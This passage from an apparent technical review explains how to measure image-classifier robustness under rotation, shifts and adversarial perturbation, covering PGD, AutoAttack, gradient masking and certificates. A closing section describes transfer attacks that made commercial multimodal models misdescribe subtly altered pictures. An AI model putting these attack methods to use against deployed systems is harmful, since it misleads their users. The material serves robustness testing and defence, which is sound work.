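| Dataset | Clean | One random transformation | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
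|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random draw. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and a search that always climbs gets stuck on one of them. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is of little use. The grid avoids both problems because it doesn't use the gradient. It is feasible only because there are three parameters. A grid with only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would have $2^{3072}$ points. The grid also needs only the network's outputs, so a developer can run it on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

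Combining rotation and translation reduced accuracy much more than either did alone. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduced accuracy to 66.2% with translation only, 24.7% with rotation only and 2.8% with both. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole original in the frame, using new networks trained on pictures with the same margin. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content doesn't explain the failures.

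### Average and worst case

Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of pictures at each of ten orientations, so its average accuracy is 95%. If the errors at different orientations are independent, the share of pictures that it gets right at all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the same pictures fail every time, the share is 95%. If no picture fails more than once, it is 50%. All three cases have the same average, so the developer has to record the results picture by picture to tell them apart.

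The measured results lie between these extremes. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after a random transformation, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after all ten transformations. The measured figure was 20%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, but the measured figure was 48%. Some pictures are therefore much more likely to be misclassified than others, and 24% of the ImageNet pictures were misclassified even before any transformation.

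For most pictures, only a few points on the grid caused errors, but for a significant fraction, at least 20% of the points did. The angles that caused errors were often scattered across the range, so a test at −30, 0 and 30 degrees can miss many failures.

Whether to use average or worst-case accuracy depends on the application. If a phone app classifies one casual photograph at a time, average accuracy over realistic angles is a fair estimate of how often it will be right. Worst-case accuracy matters more if someone can choose the angle, or if a camera takes many frames of the same object and one error is enough to cause harm.

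### What a certificate proves

The 31 angles in the grid are 2 degrees apart, and a network may fail at angles between them, so grid accuracy is an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that the network gives a particular picture the same label under every transformation in the range, including those between grid points.

A proof can start from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's scores change with the angle. Suppose that at one grid angle the score for "cat" is 2 higher than any other score, and that this lead can't shrink by more than 1.5 per degree. The label then can't change within 1.33 degrees on either side, which is more than enough to reach the midpoint between two grid angles. If the lead could shrink by 3 per degree, the label would be guaranteed for only 0.67 degrees, and the angles near the midpoint would remain unproven.

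Verifiers can also enclose all the transformed pictures in a larger set that is easier to analyse. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) does this with linear bounds on how each pixel's value changes over the range, then passes the bounds to an existing verifier. If no picture in the enclosing set can change the label, no allowed rotation can either. Such sets usually include pictures that no rotation could produce, so the verifier may fail to certify a picture that is in fact safe. This puts true worst-case accuracy between two figures that a developer can compute:

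$$
\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{grid accuracy}
$$

Here, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A certificate applies only to the picture, interpolation method and border fill used in the proof. It does not cover a new photograph, or a real camera movement that the formula describes only roughly.

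The main obstacle has been computation, because pixel values change in a complicated way as a picture rotates. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues built a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. It was fast enough to use during training, and they applied it to a network for autonomous driving. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) studied popular ImageNet networks under combined rotation, translation and scaling. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA report further gains in precision and speed, and they have released their tool as open source.

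### What retraining and voting recovered

Engstrom and colleagues also tried three ways to reduce these failures. Ordinary augmentation applies a new random rotation and shift to each training image every time it is used. Worst-of-10 training draws ten transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. Voting is applied when the trained network is used. The network classifies several randomly transformed copies of the input and outputs the most common label.

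| Method | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 74.9% |

Random augmentation restored average accuracy much more fully than worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under one random transformation from 60.9% to 90.9%, but accuracy under the grid search was still only 58.9%. On ImageNet, augmentation barely changed grid-search accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. The network became more accurate on randomly transformed pictures (68.6%) than on upright ones, probably because it had seen so few upright pictures in training. Worst-of-10 training on ImageNet raised grid-search accuracy by 21 points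 and barely reduced clean accuracy.

When the training range was wider than the test range, worst-of-10 training with voting reached 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10. Voting is not a good substitute for retraining. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised grid accuracy only to 7.9% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, because the network often misclassified the transformed copies it voted on.

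Training against small pixel changes didn't help much either. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way had a grid accuracy of 6.0%, and the equivalent MNIST network's was 1.2%, far below that of the standard MNIST network.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in a picture, so it might seem that moving the cat would only move the activations. This is true of convolution alone, but most convolutional networks also subsample, which means that they keep only some of the positions to save computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example of the effect. Take a row of eight values:

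$$
0,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1
$$

Max-pooling with a step of two keeps the larger value in each pair, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first moves one place to the left and wraps around, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average output doubles, although the pattern has only moved. This is aliasing, which occurs when the samples are too far apart to capture the detail, so the result depends on where they fall.

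The effect grows as a network adds subsampling layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculate that one network, InceptionResNetV2, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 3,600 translations. They also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time in early layers, and more often in deeper ones. A network without any subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as a similar network that subsamples, which is strong evidence that subsampling is the cause. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images. Blurring before subsampling, as Zhang proposes, reduces aliasing, but the ReLU units that follow can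 bring fine detail back.

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift or enlargement changes a network's answer, applying a fixed change to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures rather than searching for a harmful one. When they moved a cropping window diagonally by one pixel, three networks from a popular software library changed their answers for 6 to 7% of pictures. When they shrank the pictures, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the rate was 18 to 20%. For a ResNet-50 from another library, the two rates were 14% and 29%. Enlarging pictures by one pixel had a similar effect to shifting them. Either change altered the answer about 10% of the time for pictures close to the size the networks expected, and about 30% of the time for pictures shrunk to around 100 pixels.

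These networks had trained on randomly placed crops, which should have taught them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learned to ignore shifts only in pictures like those in the training set, and that photographers frame those pictures in very similar ways. For example, almost all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. The researchers measured how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest training pictures in a network's penultimate layer. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most similar pictures, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. A test on well-framed photographs will therefore overstate how stable a network will be on security camera footage, where people and objects appear near the edges.

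### Objects seen from unusual angles

Rotating a photograph of a bus doesn't show its underside, so to test changes of viewpoint, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects in random poses. They report that networks misclassify 97% of an object's possible poses.

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues drew all three rotation angles at random from the full circle. They also randomised its position and distance from the camera, keeping its centre inside the frame. They used a plain grey background and three levels of lighting. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled 3.09% of these pictures correctly for the median object, which gives the 97% error rate. This is not the error rate for real photographs, because people rarely photograph buses from below, and the random distances made many objects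 small in the frame. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the same network was right 83% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues note that people could recognise many of the misclassified poses, but they also call naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

Their results for small changes are more useful. They started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest rotation they found that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. A sideways move of two pixels or a 5% change in size could also cause an error.

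Alcorn and colleagues also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. This is weak evidence that errors transfer between networks, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses. When they retrained AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell to 6.7%. Its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%, so little of what it had learned carried over to new objects.

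### Current models

Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches rather than subsampling in the same way, so a small shift changes which pixels share a patch. Shifman and Weiss compared several models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by moving the window used to crop each one. The models included OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network trained in the usual way on ImageNet alone.

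| Model | Label changes, one random 1-pixel shift | Label changes, worst 1-pixel shift | Label changes, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest picture changes, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |

The paper's widely quoted claim that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures comes from the last column. Shifman and Weiss used each representation to find the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, and counted how often a shift changed the match. This test is strict because all the candidates show the same kind of object. The labels change far less often than the matches. DINOv2's labels change less than half as often as ResNet-50's, but so do those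 of ConvNeXt-L, which had much less training data, so more data alone is a poor explanation for the improvement. OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50, although the comparison is loose because the researchers measured its accuracy with a different kind of classifier.

They also found a way to make any of these models steadier without retraining. A fixed formula scores every crop of a given size within the picture, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. Suppose there are $m$ crop positions along each side and the winner is equally likely to be at any of them. The chance that some shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the answer is then at most

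$$
1 - \left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2
$$

With crops 150 pixels wide from a 256-pixel picture, $m$ is 107, and the limit for one-pixel shifts is about 7%. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts. In the experiments, the share of pictures for which DINOv2 kept the same nearest picture under every one-pixel shift rose from 62% to 95%, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

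Large rotations remain a problem for DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could outline objects using the model's features. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 0.76 on upright pictures to 0.46 after a quarter-turn, but hardly changed after a circular shift.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are no longer current, often failed after a shift of a few pixels or a harmless rewording of the question. Their headline result counts a question as unstable if any one of many edits changes the answer, so it is closer to a worst case than an average. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a newer but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B,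 on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Simple geometric changes altered some answers, rotation altered more, and text laid over the picture altered more than either, about 19%. Commercial models can also give different answers to the same input, so a test should include repeated runs on the unaltered picture.

Many recent benchmarks measure whether a model can judge a rotation, and a model that fails them may still recognise rotated objects. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a picture is upright or has been turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, found that the strongest of 12 models almost always detected that an object had turned, but that even coarse estimates of the angle were close to chance. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, many models could read text in a rotated picture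 but almost never correctly predicted from the original picture what it would look like after a half-turn.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to measuring recognition by testing whether models can tell if two pictures show the same character. Six models were almost perfect on English letters at different sizes, but models failed on rotated versions across several datasets. Some also made mistakes on identical pairs from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, so not every error on that dataset is due to rotation. The part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that processes pictures appeared to represent rotated copies consistently, but the full model did not use this information in its answers. Testing only the vision part of such a model may therefore overestimate the whole model's accuracy under rotation.

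## Measuring accuracy under adversarial perturbation

A grid search works for rotations and shifts, but not when an adversary can change every pixel in an image. Testers then usually use the network's gradient to search for a change that causes an error. A poor search makes a network look more robust than it is, and researchers have repeatedly published defences that failed once someone searched better.

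### The threat model

A threat model states what the adversary knows, what it may change and what it wants.

A white-box adversary knows the whole network, including its weights and any defence, and can compute gradients. A black-box adversary can only submit images and read the returned scores or labels. In a transfer attack, an adversary without the weights computes a perturbation on its own network and submits the perturbed image to the target. White-box tests are the usual standard because a network that withstands them doesn't depend on keeping its weights secret.

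The adversary may change an image only within a budget measured in a given norm, and the pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses l-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that these conventional budgets should be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged.

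An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must cause a label the adversary has chosen, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, so a network's resistance to an attack targeting one label is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to an untargeted attack.

A good result under one threat model may not hold under another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, describes a 2023 comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these attacks, the models were less accurate than random guessing.

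### A linear example

Suppose a classifier decides between "cat" and "dog" with a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat". The picture of the white cat scores 0.5, and none of its colour values is close to 0 or 1.

With a budget of 8/255, an adversary lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. In a random perturbation, a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead. As Goodfellow and colleagues' argument predicts, the aligned change in the score is about 55 times the standard deviation of the random one:

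$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{aligned:} &\quad 3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 \\
\text{random signs:} &\quad \sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017
\end{aligned}
$$

The aligned perturbation lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.46, which changes the answer to "dog". Just over half the budget would have been enough. A random perturbation would have to lower the score by 29 standard deviations to change the answer, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below 1 in $10^{179}$. A tester could try a million random perturbations, see no errors, and still know nothing about the aligned one. Both kinds change every value by the same amount, so they have the same size in either norm and differ only in direction.

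For a linear classifier, the worst case can be calculated exactly. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an l2 budget of ε, it can change by at most ε times the l2 norm of the weights, which is 0.55 here. RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5 can therefore change the score by at most 0.28, which is too little to make this classifier mislabel the cat, although the classifier does fail under the l-infinity budget.

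### One step or many

In a deep network, the gradient plays the part of the weights. Attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss rises as that probability falls. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

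The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, so every input value moves up or down by the full budget. In the linear example, this finds the exact worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the best direction at the original picture may be a poor one farther from it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

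$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which returns any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value.
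5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then start again from another random point.

For example, suppose a red value was originally 120, the budget is 8, and the step is 2. If the value has reached 127 and the gradient pushes it up again, the step takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

Even a short attack can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. The network classified 91.6% of the clean test images correctly, but it misclassified all 10,000 under PGD with 20 steps, three random starts and a budget of 0.1. Most of the errors appeared after the first step.

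The tester should keep the most damaging perturbation found for each picture, across all steps and starts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that many attack libraries return the last one instead. The paper describes AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, which gives each attack the same total budget of forward and backward passes through the network. AttackBench then plots the network's accuracy under each attack against ε and measures how far that curve lies above the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each ε.

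### The four attacks in AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester has to choose a step size and a loss, and bad choices make the network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

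Auto-PGD is an attack that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far. It takes 100 steps.

Another attack runs Auto-PGD with a different loss, because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Suppose the logits are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse". Multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change any prediction, but the probability of "dog" falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using ordinary single precision rounds to zero. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1, the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

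$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is −0.67 for the cat both before and after the multiplication, so scaling the logits can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label in CIFAR-10.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it can succeed where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

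Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful when a defence has disrupted them. It makes random changes to a picture and keeps those that bring the model's scores closer to an error, with up to 5,000 queries for each picture.

Results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack isn't enough to measure adversarial accuracy. Each network is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it, and the figures are accuracies under l-infinity perturbations of up to about 8/255.

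| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

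Madry's network was trained on adversarial images, and the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies for it that are within half a point of each other. Testing Pang's network with only the cross-entropy attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, when the true figure is zero. Croce and Hein confirmed that the scale of the logits weakened the cross-entropy attack on Atzmon's network by dividing the logits by a constant, which made the attack far more effective. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack was the most effective.

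Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 random starts.

The choice of loss affected measured accuracy more than the choice of step size. Across the 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, average accuracy under the best setting of ordinary PGD was 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

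### Signs of a failed search

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the errors the attack is meant to find. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defence may shatter the gradient, for example by rounding each colour value to one of a few levels. Tiny changes to the input then usually leave the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but a change large enough to reach the next level still affects the output. A defence may also use randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may pass its output back through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

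Gradient masking often leads to results that would be impossible if the search were working well:

| Result | Why it points to a failed search |
|---|---|
| One large step causes more errors than many small ones. | Many small steps can reach any point that one large step can. |
| A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box attack. | The white-box adversary can do everything that the black-box adversary can. |
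| Random perturbations cause errors where the attack found none. | The attack was searching the same set of perturbations. |
| A larger budget doesn't reduce accuracy. | The adversary keeps all its old options and gains new ones. |
| An unlimited budget leaves many answers correct. | The adversary can replace the picture with a picture of something else. |

Xiao's network shows the black-box sign, since the black-box Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, while the best white-box attack left it at 32.3%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks reach.

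The last two signs both appear in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025), which used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about pictures. At a budget of 255/255, which allows any picture, LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, down from 87.4%. Accuracy may not reach zero, because a model can guess some answers without looking, but an adversary with that much freedom could choose pictures that call for a different answer. Llama's accuracy was 32.4% at a budget of 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, although the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama appears more robust than LLaVA at large budgets. A weak search is a more likely explanation, since they took no more than 30 steps even at the largest budget.

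Testers often increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. This is worth doing, but accuracy may stop falling because the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, well below what Auto-PGD can reach.

A network can also pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers treat five common signs of masking as a sufficient test. The signs don't cover every case, and defences that inject random noise are a particular concern.

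### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence rounds colour values, for example, the attack can run the network normally but ignore the rounding when it computes the gradient. If the defence is random, the attack can average the gradient over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradients that were shattered, random, vanishing or exploding, and the researchers developed attacks for each type.

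Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' creators had tried to evaluate them adaptively. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

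AutoAttack appeared within weeks of that paper, and their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It catches common mistakes with little effort, so a bad result is enough to show that a defence fails, but a good result shows only that the defence withstands the attacks in the test. These counts of failed defences also can't show what share of all defences fail, because researchers choose which ones to attack.

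More recent work has found further failures. Talluri describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It was designed for cases where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the search in a poor direction. Another 2025 result is that TRADES, a well-established adversarial training method, can mask gradients with some training parameters. A third is that earlier tests overstated the robustness of diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it in many steps to try to remove the perturbation too. Those tests computed the gradients through these steps incorrectly and used too few random draws. When both faults were corrected, the measured robustness collapsed.

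### Why RobustBench excludes randomised networks

RobustBench itself runs AutoAttack on every network and also lists the lowest accuracy any other attack has reached. To make a standard test meaningful, it accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input. Defences that break these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

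Randomness also makes the meaning of robust accuracy less clear. Suppose a network classifies an altered picture correctly in 90% of runs. An adversary with one attempt succeeds 10% of the time. If it can submit the same picture 20 times and needs only one error, the probability that the network classifies it correctly every time is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Whether to score this picture as 0.9, 0.12 or 0 depends on how the system will be used.

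The randomised version of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step, which cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5. Croce and Hein used it to retest nine published results for randomised defences. Measured accuracy fell in every case, and by more than 10 points in seven. But Croce and colleagues warn that averaging gradients may not be enough. They accept that randomness can be useful, and say they will relax their restriction on randomised networks if someone finds a reliable standard test for them.

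### A randomised network from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report an unusually high result for a randomised network. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states and pull their neighbours towards the same state. The researchers train the network without adversarial pictures, first to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then to classify.

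On CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 86.8%. Under the randomised AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 samples per gradient, its robust accuracy was 76.63%, averaged over five training runs. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31% in the same test, and a network with oscillators but without the predictive training scored 64.98%. The oscillators make this attack much less effective, but it is unclear whether they remove the damaging perturbations or only make them harder to find.

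Some of the evidence suggests that the robustness is real. Accuracy fell gradually from 79.8% to 76.1% as PGD steps increased from 10 to 100, so the gradients carry some information. Accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack, was 81.8%, which is higher than the white-box figure, as expected.

Habibi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, however, computing perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 without using the oscillator network. These perturbations reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below its accuracy under the white-box attack, which had full access to the network. The white-box attack therefore missed damaging perturbations within the budget. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

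The 76.63% is best read as the accuracy that remains under two particular attacks. The transfer result already lowers the upper limit on robust accuracy, and counting every picture misclassified under either attack would lower it further. The combined accuracy would be close to 70.6% if the same pictures tended to be misclassified under both, and about 60.4% if there were no overlap.

Several adaptive tests could narrow this down. One is to start PGD from the transferred perturbations, which already work on many images. Another is to transfer perturbations from a second oscillator network, which should resemble the target more closely than a ResNet-50 does. An attack could also target the oscillators' internal states instead of the final scores, or use several hundred samples per gradient instead of 20. All the l-infinity results on CIFAR-10 use a perturbation budget of 8/255. A test at much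 larger budgets would show whether accuracy falls to zero, as it should.

The simplest missing test is the standard AutoAttack, with all four attacks, on a version of the network without randomness. Habibi and colleagues trained such a version and report a robust accuracy of 76.81%, so random starting states don't explain the high score. The randomised AutoAttack includes only the two versions of Auto-PGD and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. Testing a deterministic network would also let anyone repeat the result exactly.

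### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a sequence of images leading to a misclassification, and some researchers have looked for signs of robustness in that sequence. Durgule tested the idea by comparing the undefended Fashion-MNIST network with two copies trained on adversarial images, one with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and the other 0.2.

| Training | Clean | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
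|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 pictures that the network had classified correctly. The main results come from attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

At a budget of 0.1, the loss rose in much the same way for the two adversarially trained networks, with final values about 12.5% apart, and their accuracies differed by only 2.3 points. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, but this compares loss at one budget with accuracy at another. Similar loss curves are unsurprising given the similar accuracies at 0.1. The results do show that a test at one budget can miss a large difference at another.

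The evidence on gradient direction is stronger. Durgule measured how closely gradients at successive steps agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks were about equally accurate at this budget, so stable gradients are neither necessary for robustness nor a measure of it.

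Durgule found the number of steps before the first error more informative. This is partly true by definition, since robust accuracy is the share of pictures the network classifies correctly at all 20 steps. All the results come from one small network design and one simple dataset. They give no reason to replace robust accuracy with a measure of the path, though a record of the path may help a tester work out why an attack failed.

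### Current multimodal models

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) tested six commercial models that accept both pictures and text, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The models confidently misdescribed pictures that had been subtly altered but looked ordinary to a person. In several hundred attacks on two kinds of task, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

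The researchers had no access to these models' weights. They computed the perturbations on public models using techniques about ten years old, and the perturbations transferred. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. The models followed their instructions, and their answers matched what they had perceived, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address the problem.

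The researchers chose the tasks and the false content, and other choices could give a higher or lower success rate, so this rate is not a robust accuracy. The study does show that scale and broad training had not removed the weakness from leading models by the spring of 2026, and that keeping the weights secret is not enough protection.

For open models, a tester can compute the gradients directly. Fox and colleagues found errors even at small budgets, with LLaVA's accuracy falling from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255. Their search was probably weak, so the true accuracy at that budget is likely lower. An outside tester of a closed model can use only black-box and transfer attacks, so a low success rate may mean only that the perturbations didn't transfer.

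## Comparing activation patterns under noise and geometric change

When a network's prediction stays the same after a small change to an image, its activations may have barely changed, or they may have changed a lot, almost enough to change the prediction. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but a tester who has the network's weights can tell them apart by comparing the activations for the original and altered images.

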